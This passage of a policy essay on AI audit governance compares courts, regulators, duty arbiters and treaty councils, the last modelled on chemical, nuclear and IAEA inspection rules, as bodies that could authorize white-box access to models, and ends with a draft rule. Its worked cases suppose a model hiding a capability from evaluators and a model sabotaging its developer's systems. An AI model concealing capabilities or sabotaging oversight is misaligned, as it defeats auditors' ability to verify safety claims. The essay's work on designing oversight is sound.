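A developer would find it hard to capture a judge. Federal judges in the United States serve for life, and many courts assign cases at random. Judges usually give written reasons in contested cases, and a higher court can overturn their decisions. But a judge who signs a routine warrant often explains very little, so a rule for AI audits should require at least a short written reason for each decision.

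Political blocking is harder to prevent, because a court acts only when somebody brings it a case. Auditors should therefore be able to apply to the court directly, as British company auditors can, instead of depending on an agency to apply for them.

A court's authority also normally ends at the border. In December 2013, an American judge issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. The case was still before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law in March 2018 to cover data that companies like Microsoft control, wherever they store it. A statute could apply the same rule to model weights, but only for developers within the court's jurisdiction. If a foreign developer had no staff or assets in the country, a judge could at most bar its model from the local market.

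Both large and small companies can delay access. Microsoft could easily afford more than four years of litigation, while Barlow ran a local plumbing and electrical business. He turned an inspector away in September 1975 and ignored a court order that winter, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour 32 months after the visit. A developer with a release planned for day 21 needs to delay access for only two or three weeks.

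A judge could take away the benefit of delay by ordering the developer not to release the model until the court rules on access. But to get such an order in an American court, the agency would normally have to show that it is likely to win, and its best evidence might be in the model it hasn't yet been able to inspect.

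## The executive council of a treaty organization decides

A court can do little about a foreign developer that has no staff or assets within its reach. A treaty can address this because the developer's home state agrees in advance to admit international inspectors. Several treaties leave decisions about the most sensitive inspections to an executive council, a committee of member states that runs the organization between meetings of the full membership. No treaty gives such a council power over AI models. The voting rules below are documented, but applying them to AI is an inference.

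### Green lights and red lights

A green-light rule allows an inspection only if enough members vote for it, while a red-light rule allows it unless enough members vote to stop it.

Under a green-light rule, an inspection needs *q* votes from a council of *n* members to go ahead, so any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes. Under a red-light rule, the inspection goes ahead unless *q* members vote to stop it. If the threshold counts all members, a government that abstains or stays away to avoid taking sides hurts the inspection under a green-light rule and helps it under a red-light rule.

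The table applies this arithmetic to four agreements. The test ban treaty bars the accusing and accused states from voting, so its second figure assumes that both sit on the council.

| Agreement | Who can ask | Rule | Smallest group that can block | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | 31 | 12 hours to vote, about five days to get into the site |
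| Nuclear test ban, new inspection | Any member state | 30 of 51 in favour | 22, or 20 | 96 hours to vote, six days for inspectors to arrive |
| Nuclear test ban, drilling | The inspectors | 26 of 51 in favour | 26, or 24 | 72 hours to vote |
| IAEA special inspection | The Director General | Majority of those voting on a board of 35 | The Director General alone, or 18 if the whole board votes | None |
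| 2015 Iran deal | The IAEA | 5 of 8 in favour | 4 | 24 days from the request for access |

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41. The accusing and accused states may not take part in the decision, but the threshold remains 31 even if both sit on the council. In that case, the inspection goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members decline to vote against it.

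The council's discussions are not allowed to delay the inspectors, who can reach the country 12 hours after the accused state is notified of the request. The state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A violator could remove a lot of evidence in that time, but no other procedure in the table gets inspectors into a new site as fast.

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the executive council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours of the request. The accusing state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on lawfully gathered technical intelligence. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself.

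The default changes once the inspectors are at work. They send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods where possible and go further only as needed. To drill for samples, they must return to the council, and 26 members must vote in favour. Drilling is the closest parallel in these treaties to escalating an AI audit.

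Drilling needs fewer votes than the inspection itself, probably because the council has already accepted the grounds for suspicion by then and the inspectors can point to what they have found on the site. An AI treaty could copy this, with a high threshold for opening an audit and a lower one, on a shorter deadline, for moving from a model's outputs to its internals. But members could still prevent the escalation by doing nothing.

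### The IAEA and the Iran deal

IAEA inspectors make most of their visits, including the complementary access described earlier, without a vote. When a state has given the agency too little information, the agency can seek a special inspection, but this at first requires the state's agreement. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency must consult the state, which can take a disagreement to the Board of Governors. Either side can also ask for three arbitrators, but appointing them can take two months.

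If the Director General reports the problem and the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on the state to act without delay, even while arbitration continues.

NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024) describes a board of 35 members that generally meets five times a year. The agency's statute lets the Board decide most questions by a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count. Twelve members could prevent a vote by staying away, because the Board needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. But the easiest way to block a special inspection is for the Director General not to report the problem.

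The 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, known as the JCPOA, added a procedure for sites that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, reproduces the steps:

1. The IAEA explains its concerns and asks Iran for clarification.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy the IAEA, it requests access, and the two sides have 14 days to settle the matter.
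3. If they fail, a Joint Commission has seven days to advise on what Iran must do.
4. Iran has three days to do it.

The commission's eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Under the JCPOA's *Annex IV*, it decided disputes over access by consensus or by five votes in favour, and Iran could vote on its own case. Alterman explains in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that Western governments wanted to prevent Russia and China from blocking an inspection on their own. Even with Iran, the two had only three votes, one too few to block. But the five Western members could order access without the other three only if all five agreed.

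This safeguard depended on the number of seats. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the commission had only seven members, but the annex still required five votes. Iran, Russia and China could now block access together, which the negotiators had tried to prevent. A rule requiring a majority of current members would have lowered the threshold to four votes. The commission worked in confidence, and there is no public record of a vote on access.

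Alterman also points out that Iran had no deadline for answering the IAEA's first questions, so the 24-day period might start very late. A rule for AI audits should start the clock when the auditor first asks the developer to explain a finding.

### A council of twenty

Suppose an AI treaty creates a council of 20 states. An auditor requests white-box access to a model whose developer is based in a state with no seat. Nine members join that state in opposing the inspection, and the other eleven support it.

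| Rule | Smallest blocking group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, 11 votes in favour | 10 | Goes ahead, but only if all eleven supporters vote |
| Green light, 12 votes in favour | 9 | Blocked |
| Green light, 14 votes in favour | 7 | Blocked, with two opponents to spare |
| Red light, 11 votes to stop it | 11 | Goes ahead, because the opponents are two votes short |
| Red light, 15 votes to stop it | 15 | Goes ahead, because the opponents are six votes short |

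Twelve votes out of 20 is close to the share that the test ban treaty requires. Under that rule, the home state's allies would block an inspection that most of the council wanted.

But a red-light rule also makes it easier to force through an unjustified inspection. Suppose the home state's rivals request an inspection as a pretext for learning the developer's methods. If an inspection needs 14 votes in favour, they must persuade 14 members, but if stopping it takes 15 votes, they need only six members who refuse to stop it. On the Chemical Weapons Convention's council, at most 11 members are needed to protect a request in this way.

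Penalties partly address the abuse of inspection requests. Under the test ban treaty, if the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the accusing state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. These penalties might deter a small state with few other ways to obtain information, but a large state may accept them if it expects to learn how a rival trains its best model.

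The rules also differ in speed. In the earlier worked example, the request comes on day 8, and on day 21 the developer decides whether to release the model. A council that voted within 72 hours, as the rule for drilling requires, would decide by day 11. The chemical treaty's timetable would give access between days 11 and 13. The Iran deal's 24 days would end around day 32, even if the developer answered the first questions immediately.

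These calculations assume that the delegates are available and have instructions. Delegates usually vote as their governments decide, and a government may need to consult several ministries about a technically detailed request. A red-light rule works better when governments are slow, because the inspection goes ahead if they miss the deadline.

### North Korea, 1993

The best-known request for a special inspection shows that winning the vote may not secure access. In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated more, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. On 9 February 1993, Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military.

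The Board acted fairly quickly. Its members looked at the photographs in a closed meeting. On 25 February, they called the access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for the inspections. On 1 April, the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council.

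The Security Council adopted a resolution in May that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China and Pakistan abstained. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in October 1994 it reached an agreement with the United States that postponed the disputed inspections for years. The inspections never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

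North Korea had few supporters on the Board, so a different voting rule would have changed little. The Board could not force a determined state to open the sites. The Security Council could impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could veto them. UNSCOM later ran into the same difficulty in Iraq. A majority on an AI council might likewise order white-box access but depend on a second body, whose members hold vetoes, to enforce it.

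The episode did lead to reform. In 1995, an IAEA paper listed the problems in North Korea among the reasons for giving inspectors a better chance of detecting secret nuclear work. The Additional Protocol followed two years later.

The IAEA has been reluctant to request special inspections since then. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that the agency later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and refused further access. Olli Heinonen, who had recently stepped down as head of the agency's inspections, called for a special inspection in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), arguing that the agency's reluctance put its authority and credibility in question. The Director General never requested a special inspection.

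In June 2011, the Board reported Syria to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The decision would have failed if the rules had required a majority of all 35 members. An AI council that wants to make decisions despite cautious governments could use a red-light rule or, like the IAEA, leave abstentions out of the count.

A state can also keep a legal way to refuse inspections. Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the president can deny an inspection that may threaten national security. The government must also obtain a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner doesn't consent. The president alone can therefore stop a challenge inspection that the international council may need 31 votes to stop. If an AI treaty came with a similar law, a president would probably have a plausible security reason to deny access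 to the weights of a leading model. The treaty should therefore bar such exceptions in national law, or at least treat their use as a refusal that has consequences.

### The inspection nobody has requested

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so the convention's red-light rule has never been tested.

An optimistic explanation is that the threat of an inspection deters violations and that states settle their doubts in other ways. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty's inspections, carried out more than 5,000 routine ones in 86 countries in its first 17 years. Members are also supposed to consult each other first, and a state must answer questions within 10 days. But states have continued to accuse each other without asking for a challenge inspection. Cuba has accused the United States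 of breaking the treaty at Guantanamo Bay, and Britain accused Russia after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018.

The other explanation is that the drawbacks of a request are too great for the state making it. That state must accuse another government, may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and risks a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the five days to clear the site, the accused state can say the inspection proved its innocence.

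In April 2018, for example, the United States, Britain and France responded to a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma by bombing three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They had not used their right to have the sites inspected. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one of the targets and argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. They may have expected Syria to obstruct the inspectors, and the treaty organization already had a separate mission investigating attacks there.

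The downsides of making a request seem to explain these cases better than deterrence does, because the accusers said they had evidence and were very unlikely to lose a vote. Deterrence may still explain why there haven't been more violations. Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will lose its power to deter if nobody uses it.

A state that suspected a foreign AI developer would have similar reasons to hesitate, and it might also worry about inspections of its own companies. An AI treaty should therefore let the organization's technical staff request white-box access, as the IAEA's can. The Syrian case shows that an international official may also be reluctant to make a request, so the treaty could list test results that require the staff to file one. Nobody would then have to make an accusation. But the treaty's negotiators would have to agree on the list, and developers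 would learn which results to avoid.

The test ban treaty has no record of inspections because it isn't in force. The organization preparing for the treaty rehearsed an inspection in Jordan in 2014, but an exercise can't show how the 51 governments on the executive council would vote on a real accusation. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. An AI treaty could also fail to take effect if it required ratification by every state with a leading developer, because any one of those states could block all inspections by never ratifying.

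### What drafts of an AI treaty propose

Proposals for an AI treaty borrow from these agreements but are mainly about computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and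 the coalition would monitor them. Many current models already exceed the upper limit, so this agreement is far more drastic than an auditing rule would need.

At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to AI chips in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in one place. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips through whistleblowers, power consumption data, challenge inspections and other methods. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

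All of this differs from white-box access to a finished model. An inspector may not need to see any activations to find out how much computing power a developer is using. But the inspector might have to look at code and training records, which can be as sensitive as the weights, to check whether training used an approved method.

An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and others could join later. Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to require only a few parties, so that it can adapt quickly. They give special weight to the two countries' efforts to verify each other's compliance, because neither would trust the other.

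Any voting rule for inspections is awkward on a council with only two members. If both must approve an inspection, the developer's home state can veto it. If the home state may not vote, its rival decides alone. A red-light rule that requires both votes to stop an inspection also leaves the decision to the rival. Because the leading developers are concentrated in these two countries, one of the two members would usually be the developer's home state, and a neutral majority could form only after other states joined.

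Two rivals can avoid the problem by agreeing on a quota instead of voting. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that. Neither side had to prove its suspicion, and the quota limited how much either could abuse the right. For example, an AI agreement could allow each side ten white-box inspections a year. But a quota doesn't help if one side stops cooperating. Russia halted American inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February.

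### Secrets in front of rival states

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. A council adds to this risk because its members are governments, some of which may want the developer's secrets for their own companies or armed forces.

The existing treaties protect secrets mainly at the site. The chemical weapons and test ban treaties both let the inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to the inspection. Under the test ban treaty, the state may not use this right to hide a violation, and if it restricts access, it must try to show its compliance in some other way. In an AI audit, the developer could run the auditor's analysis itself and let the auditor check the code and the log.

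The treaties have looser rules on who reads the results. Under the test ban treaty, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft report and to identify information that should stay with the organization's staff. The Director-General follows the state's suggestions "wherever possible" and then sends the report to every member state. The IAEA's model agreement is stricter. It bars the agency from passing on what it learns, except for specific information that the Board and staff need for their work. An AI treaty should adopt the IAEA's rule or a stricter one. In the earlier worked example, if the auditor finds that extra training nearly doubles a model's score on a hacking test, the council needs to know that the developer's claim was false, but not the training recipe, which would help any member that wanted a better hacking model.

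Requesting an inspection can also reveal secrets. To win votes, the auditor has to explain its suspicion to the council's members, as the IAEA did in 1993 with photographs from American spy satellites. For an AI model, the evidence might be transcripts that show how to get around a safety filter. A few technical staff with security clearance could examine the transcripts and tell the council only whether the request met the treaty's standard. Members would then have to trust the staff, and a state that wanted to block the inspection could complain that it hadn't seen the evidence.

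The nationality of observers and inspectors creates a further difficulty. Under both the chemical and the test ban treaties, the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state should normally accept, and the inspection report records any refusal. It would be hard to justify letting an observer from a rival government into a room where an auditor is reading a model's activations. The accusations of spying against UNSCOM show how much damage even suspicion can do. The IAEA lets a state object to individual inspectors. A similar rule for audits would reduce the fear of spying, but a state could stall an audit by objecting repeatedly, and few specialists in white-box work come from countries without an interest in the result.

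### Political legitimacy

The strongest argument for a council is that states might accept its decisions when they would accept nobody else's. China is unlikely to let an American judge or the European Commission order access to a Chinese developer's weights, and the United States would object just as strongly if a Chinese court ordered access to an American developer's. A council gives each country a say in the rules and lets it see that they also apply to its rivals. It can also represent countries that have no leading developer but would suffer if a dangerous model escaped control.

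The way members are chosen can undermine a council's impartiality. The test ban treaty divides its 51 council seats among six regions and reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states chosen mainly for their nuclear capabilities. Thirteen of the IAEA Board's 35 members hold their seats by designation, which favours countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI council built the same way would give lasting influence to the home states of the largest developers. Those states might not join without such seats, but on the council they would judge their own companies' competitors.

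Developers would find it hard to bribe a council of 20 governments, but they would have a better chance of persuading their home government to protect them. That government could then offer other members trade concessions or military help for their votes. Alterman expected similar bargaining under the Iran deal, where a state that wanted an inspection would have had to win over its partners in talks that could have covered any issue between them. He also noted that these partners might hesitate to pursue an inspection that could endanger the whole deal. Members of an AI council would also be tempted to avoid such inspections, because a state angry about one inspection could threaten to leave the treaty.

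Councils also explain their decisions poorly. The test ban treaty requires its Director-General to tell all members about a decision within 24 hours, but its inspection rules don't require members to give reasons for their votes. Under the Iran deal, members could ask for a recorded vote, but only the other participants would learn how each had voted. On an AI council, a member that voted against white-box access, or withheld its vote, should have to state which part of the request failed and send that explanation to the auditor. This wouldn't stop a government from voting for political reasons, but other states could see when its explanation didn't fit the evidence.

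Governments might also keep most of a council's legitimacy without having it rule on every request. The IAEA's Board approved the text of the Additional Protocol once, and inspectors have since used it for visits that might have failed if each had needed a vote. An AI council could approve the grounds for access, the security measures and the notice periods in advance. States would still argue over the text, but before anyone knew which developer it would affect first.

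## Combining the options: deadlines, refusals and appeals

If a treaty council approves the grounds for access in advance, somebody else has to apply them to each request. Domestic rules will probably need to divide the work too, because every authorizing body is weak on at least one of the four measures. An asterisk in the table marks a rating inferred from another field or from an estimate.

| Who decides | Speed | Resistance to capture | Resistance to political blocking | Accountability |
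|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (today's default) | Same day if willing, otherwise no limit | None, since it rules on its own case | Low: one company can stop a request | Low: some evaluators may publish refusals, but no outsider can overturn them |
| Auditor alone | High*: 24 hours' notice | Low* if the developer picks and pays it, better with random assignment | High*: nobody votes | Low*, unless someone reviews its choices |
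| Regulator (European Commission) | Low*: 10 to 20 working days, or 30 if it waits for an alert from the scientific panel | Medium*: takes no fees from developers, but relies on what they disclose | Low*: trade pressure could stop a request | Medium: courts can review access, but hardly ever inaction |
| Duty arbiter | High*: 48 hours | Medium*: depends on who fills the roster | Medium*: governments can leave seats empty | High* if it must give written reasons |
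| Court | High* by telephone, low* if the developer fights | High*: secure tenure | High* if auditors can apply directly | High*: reasons and appeals |
| Treaty council, red-light rule | Medium*: three to five days on paper | Medium*: hard to bribe, but open to bargaining between governments | High*: 15 of 20 votes to stop an inspection | Low*: members need not explain their votes |

The court has the best ratings overall, but it is slow when a developer contests the request, which is when speed matters most. The arbiter's rating for speed is the least certain in the table, because nobody has tried a 48-hour ruling on white-box access.

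### Fourteen days to release

Suppose an auditor with black-box access runs output tests on a Monday, day 0, and the results suggest that a model is hiding a capability. The developer plans to release the model on Monday, day 14. The day count includes weekends because treaty deadlines do. If the white-box analysis takes six working days, the auditor must start by Friday, day 4, to finish before the release.

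The auditor asks for white-box access on day 0. The developer already has a suitable interface and can open it as soon as it is required to. In the contested column, the developer uses every objection and delay it can find.

| Rule | Developer cooperates | Developer contests every step | Where the timing comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Day 0 | Never | OpenAI let METR's investigators start on the day they agreed terms |
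| Auditor alone | Day 1 | No limit | 24-hour notice for nuclear inspectors; Iran held out for about seven months |
| European Commission | Day 14 | Day 28 | Assumed: five working days to consult the Board and five to open access. A hearing adds 10 |
| Duty arbiter | Day 2 | Day 2, or months later if a court suspends the ruling | Assumed 48-hour limit; an Irish court suspended an investigation of X for eleven months |
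| Panel of three, chosen after the request | Day 21 | After day 70 | Assumed timetable; UNCITRAL limits for choosing members |
| Duty judge | Day 2 | About day 110 | Assumed two-day hearing; the first court order against Barlow's firm |
| Treaty council, red-light rule | Day 3 | Day 5, or never if the state refuses | Chemical Weapons Convention; North Korea's refusal in 1993 |
| Treaty council, green-light rule | Day 3 | Never, if enough members withhold their votes | 72-hour vote on drilling under the test ban treaty |

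If the developer cooperates, six of the eight rules give access by day 4. If the developer contests every step, only the duty arbiter gives access by then, and only if no court suspends the ruling. The red-light council misses the deadline by a day even when the state eventually complies. The Commission's dates may be optimistic, because its power to demand access may not cover a model before it goes on the market.

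### When a deadline passes without an answer

If the developer doesn't answer a request, the arbiter can rule on the auditor's evidence. It is harder to say what should happen if the arbiter misses the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, a slow or timid arbiter can block an audit without giving a reason. But if it counts as full approval, an auditor could get the model's weights without review by filing many requests just before a weekend.

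A compromise is to let the auditor use a monitored interface to read the activations it requested while the arbiter decides. Until the arbiter rules, the auditor could not copy or change anything, and it could have only one request open per audit.

The release needs its own default. The voluntary American framework discussed in De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) allows the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when that time runs out, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. The government's handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went through a two-week restricted rollout, showed the need for such a rule, because the framework did not define when the period began, what justified an extension, or what happened when time ran out.

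Both defaults stop an official from blocking something by doing nothing, although one favours the auditor and the other favours the developer. But a developer could stall for two weeks and then release the model by default, so each day that the developer is late should push the release back by a day.

### Appeals, evidence and narrower access

If an appeal suspends access, the developer in the 14-day case can keep the auditor from finishing just by filing one. Even a quick ruling, within 10 days, would come too late. But if access continues, a developer that wins its appeal can't undo the disclosure of its secrets. The auditor should therefore keep reading activations through the interface during an appeal, but not receive a copy of the weights until the appeal is decided.

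If the results might reveal a secret, the auditor could run the analysis while the arbiter keeps the results sealed until the court rules. This works when the auditor can plan the whole analysis in advance, but works badly when each result determines the next test.

Apollo Research lists what an outside assessor would examine to judge how a model was trained to behave: intermediate checkpoints, training transcripts, training environments, reward signals, fine-tuning data and how the developer responded to warning signs. The auditor should be able to demand on day 0 that the developer preserve all this evidence, without having to prove anything, because preserving it requires little more than storage.

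The developer must also keep the model in a usable form, which OpenAI did not do with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Preservation protects only the evidence. An auditor could still find the hidden capability in a saved checkpoint after day 14, but by then customers would have the model.

Only the arbiter should be able to narrow a request over the auditor's objection. The developer can offer narrower access at once, and the auditor should be able to start using it without giving up the rest of the request. A court can strike out an unlawful item, but it should send technical questions back to the arbiter, because a judge is unlikely to know whether activations from one layer are enough or two are needed. An auditor that narrows its own request to avoid a dispute should put the original on file so that a reviewer can see what it gave up.

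Emergency access makes sense when waiting for the arbiter would defeat the purpose of the request. The auditor can wait 48 hours when the release is two weeks away, but not if the developer moves it to the next morning, or if tests suggest sabotage by a model the developer already uses to run its own systems. In those cases, the auditor could start work through the monitored interface and seek approval afterwards, as American officials can with emergency surveillance.

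### A draft rule in nine clauses

This draft combines the bodies. No such rule exists, and its numbers come from the precedents and assumptions already described.

1. From the first day of an audit, the developer keeps every checkpoint, log and training record within the audit's scope, in usable form, until 90 days after the final report.
2. The auditor decides on grey-box access. It gives the developer 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and a list of what it will open.
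3. A duty arbiter decides on white-box access within 48 hours of a request. The developer has the first 24 hours to answer. The arbiter grants, narrows or refuses the request in writing.
4. If the arbiter misses the deadline, the auditor may read the activations it listed through a monitored interface until the arbiter rules. It may not copy the weights or change the model.
5. In an emergency, the auditor may start reading activations immediately, on the same conditions, if it tells the arbiter within two hours. The arbiter confirms or ends the access within 48 hours.
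6. Either side may appeal to a court within 10 days. Access through the interface continues during the appeal, but the auditor may not take away weights or training records until the court rules.
7. Each day that the developer is late in opening access postpones the release by a day. Otherwise, the access dispute does not delay the release.
8. If the audit is an international inspection, the treaty council receives the request when the arbiter does. It has the same 48 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote of all its members. It cannot order, widen or narrow access.
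9. The arbiter publishes a record of every request and its outcome.

In the 14-day case, the auditor gives notice on day 0 and gets grey-box access on day 1. It reads the model's reasoning traces, finds they don't settle the question, and files a white-box request that evening. The arbiter rules by the evening of day 3, and the analysis runs from day 4 to day 11. That leaves the developer only the weekend to correct factual errors in the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues want every audited company to have that opportunity.

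Trying grey-box access first therefore uses up almost all the slack. An auditor that already has strong evidence could instead file both requests on day 0, so that white-box access would begin on day 2. It could withdraw the white-box request if the reasoning traces turned out to be enough.

A developer gains much less by contesting every step than it would under the other rules. It can appeal on day 3, but the auditor keeps working during the appeal. If the developer refuses to open the interface until day 9, the auditor finishes on day 16 and the release moves from day 14 to day 20.

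Developers could object to clause 2, since reasoning traces can contain valuable know-how. They should be able to ask the arbiter to end grey-box access that goes too far, but they would have to comply until the arbiter decides. The auditor needs this access quickly because the arbiter will want to know what the auditor found with it.

A contract could contain most of these clauses. But it could not stop a judge from suspending an arbiter's ruling, and a developer that broke clause 7 might only owe damages. A statute would be a safer basis for both. Clause 8 needs a treaty, and its three-quarters threshold might be hard to negotiate, because a state with few allies on the council could not protect its own developers.

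### Where each layer could fail

| Layer | How it could fail | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The developer deletes or swaps a checkpoint | The checkpoint's digital fingerprint doesn't match the registered one |
| Auditor | It stops asking for access, to stay on good terms with the developer | It makes far fewer requests than other auditors of the same developer, or a second team finds what it missed |
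| Arbiter | It favours developers, or narrows requests until they are useless | It refuses far more requests than its colleagues, or auditors keep reporting that they cannot test the claim |
| Court | It suspends access routinely or takes too long | Developers drop their appeals soon after release |
| Treaty council | A group of states protects its own companies, or nobody dares to request an inspection | The same members vote to stop every inspection of one country's developers, or years pass without a request |

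Some of these signs are unreliable until there have been many cases. Suppose twelve arbiters receive requests at random and refuse 30 percent on average. After four requests each, at least one of the twelve will probably have refused three or more by luck alone. After twelve requests each, the chance that any of them has refused nine or more by luck is only about 2 percent. But 144 requests could take many years in a field with few audits, so reviewers should read a sample of the decisions as well as the counts.

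### When the developer still refuses

Fines are the most familiar penalty, but for companies large enough for the EU's percentage cap to apply, the maximum is 3 percent of annual turnover, or only about 11 days' worth.

A delayed release works better because the developer gains nothing by stalling. It also does less damage to customers than withdrawing a model they already use. In the summer of 2026, the US government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. According to De Mooy, the shutdown affected every customer that relied on them, without warning. But delaying release puts little pressure on a developer that is using the model only internally. In that case, a rule could limit internal use until the developer grants access.

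The auditor can also qualify its opinion, which means endorsing the developer's claim except for the part it could not check. For example, it might write that it found no sign of a hidden hacking ability but could not examine the model's activations because the developer refused access on day 3. If the missing part is central to the claim, the auditor should give no opinion, as in an audit of a company's accounts.

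METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows a different kind of limit. METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. An auditor's report should distinguish between what the auditor couldn't examine and what it examined but can't show. The auditor doesn't know the answer in the first case, but it may in the second, and readers then have to trust it.

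Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a reason to avoid a qualified opinion. Investors might care too. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever. Buyers of those shares might care more than chatbot users if an audit lacked a conclusion about safety.

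Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, but under those standards an accountant issues an adverse opinion only with evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden capability when developers of sound models rarely refuse. The flagged model in the earlier example had a 24 percent chance of hiding a capability. If developers refuse access for 60 percent of models with a hidden capability and 30 percent of sound ones, a refusal raises that chance to 39 percent. If a secure interface removes most of the innocent reasons for refusing, so that developers refuse for only 5 percent of sound models, a refusal raises the chance to 79 percent.

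This reasoning assumes that the developer knows, or at least suspects, what the auditor would find. A developer that withholds internal test results its staff have read probably does. But it may not know what is in activations that nobody has analysed, in which case its refusal reveals little about the model. An adverse inference is therefore more reasonable for withheld documents than for withheld activations. For activations, a qualified opinion and a delayed release are better responses.

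### When the auditor misuses its access

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks in October 2026 in which AI companies worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the developer's staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

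A developer that watched the evaluators would also learn what they were looking for. Brundage and colleagues want an environment in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the tests. The arbiter could satisfy both the developer and the evaluators by keeping a detailed log and letting the developer read it after the final report, or earlier if there were signs of a leak.

A ban on working for two developers at once would be reasonable for individuals but hard on organizations. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. METR also agreed to assess OpenAI. An organization-wide ban would force METR to give up one of the two developers, whereas under a ban on individuals it could assess both with separate teams that keep their notes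 apart.

The log should record who opened what and when, which operations they ran, and what data left the environment. It should also separate what a person read from what only an AI agent read, because a reviewer who saw only that a transcript had been "examined" might assume that a person had read it. Mother Jones reported that the Hugging Face investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, and that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

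Brundage and colleagues propose clear liability for breaches of confidentiality, along with professional sanctions. They estimate that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so unlimited liability could be many times the value of the contract and drive auditors out of the field. A small nonprofit could never pay for a leaked frontier model. It would make more sense to cap liability for honest mistakes, cover it through insurance, and reserve unlimited liability for deliberate theft.

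Developers should not be able to use liability to punish auditors for unfavorable findings. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits in such cases. The draft rule could require a developer, before suing, to show the arbiter evidence from the log that the auditor had broken its terms. An auditor that opened irrelevant files could lose the right to use emergency access, and one that deliberately leaked secrets could lose its accreditation. The body that oversees auditors should decide on these penalties, because developers could use the power to exclude auditors to get rid of strict ones.

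### Public records of requests and refusals

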